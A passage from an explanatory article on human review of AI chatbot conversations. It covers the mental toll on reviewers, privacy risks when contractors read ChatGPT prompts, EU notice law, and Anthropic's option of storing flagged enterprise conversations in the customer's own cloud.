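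The best-known evidence of harm to reviewers comes from earlier kinds of moderation. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said that violent images and videos had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing. In 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for a safety tool that OpenAI was building. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Text may affect people less than video, and four interviews cannot show how common such harm is, but they do show that reading alone can cause it.

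A company can limit the hours each person spends reading disturbing conversations, but it then has to hire more reviewers. If reviewers read for three hours a day instead of six, the company needs twice as many of them for the same queue. Counselling and time off add to the cost. Reducing false alarms also helps, because reviewers then spend less time on distressing conversations where their review protects nobody.

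### Loss of privacy

Any conversation a reviewer opens may be one the user thought was private. In the example, reviewers who read everything one evaluator flags see 998 acceptable conversations, and adding an unrelated second evaluator exposes another 988. A random audit exposes conversations from about 600 people who had not been singled out for any reason.

Cox revealed in September 2026 that contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts for OpenAI. The contractors may see whole conversations, and they rate and criticise the replies, for example to make ChatGPT flatter people less. One person who works with the prompts did not think users would imagine that a contractor was analysing what they wrote.

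The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first. But OpenAI acknowledges on its page for the model that it can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers, according to Constantin. Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the user lives. Even a perfect filter would leave in the events a user describes, and a friend or colleague might recognise someone from an unusual illness or a family dispute.

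Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It says this applies to users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page.

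Hiding usernames from contractors may not be enough under EU law. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The court held that an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when it collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. On this reading, OpenAI would still have to tell users about the contractors.

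Constantin goes slightly too far in treating the matter as settled. The case concerned an EU agency under a regulation for EU institutions. The general law for companies has very similar wording, so courts would probably interpret it the same way, but the court did not consider ChatGPT or decide whether a help page gives adequate notice. A duty to inform people also does not forbid human review. Showing people a clear notice when they start using a chatbot would cost a company almost nothing, although it might discourage some users from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

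### Leaving the data with the customer

Businesses have another reason to object to outside reviewers, since their conversations may contain legal advice, bank records or drug safety reports. Some had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began keeping conversations for 30 days. It argued that serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so checking a single exchange would not reveal it. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the change hard to accept.

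Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic there for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read anything. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own.

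Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who choose to store the data pay their cloud provider for storing, reading and moving it. They also have to review the flags themselves. But a bank's reviewers, for example, already have permission to see its records and know what its employees normally do, so they may recognise a false alarm faster than an outsider would.

The arrangement works well against misuse by a customer's employee or by someone using a stolen password. It works less well when the customer itself is responsible, because the flags then go to the organisation with the most reason to ignore them. Anthropic could send evidence about the child-abuse violations described earlier because its own staff received the flags.

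Anthropic may also find it harder to measure how well its evaluators work. To calculate precision, it would need customers to report which flags were correct. Estimating recall would require them to read some unflagged conversations, and they have little incentive to spend staff time on that.

People without a business account do not get this choice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the earlier retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable class of models.
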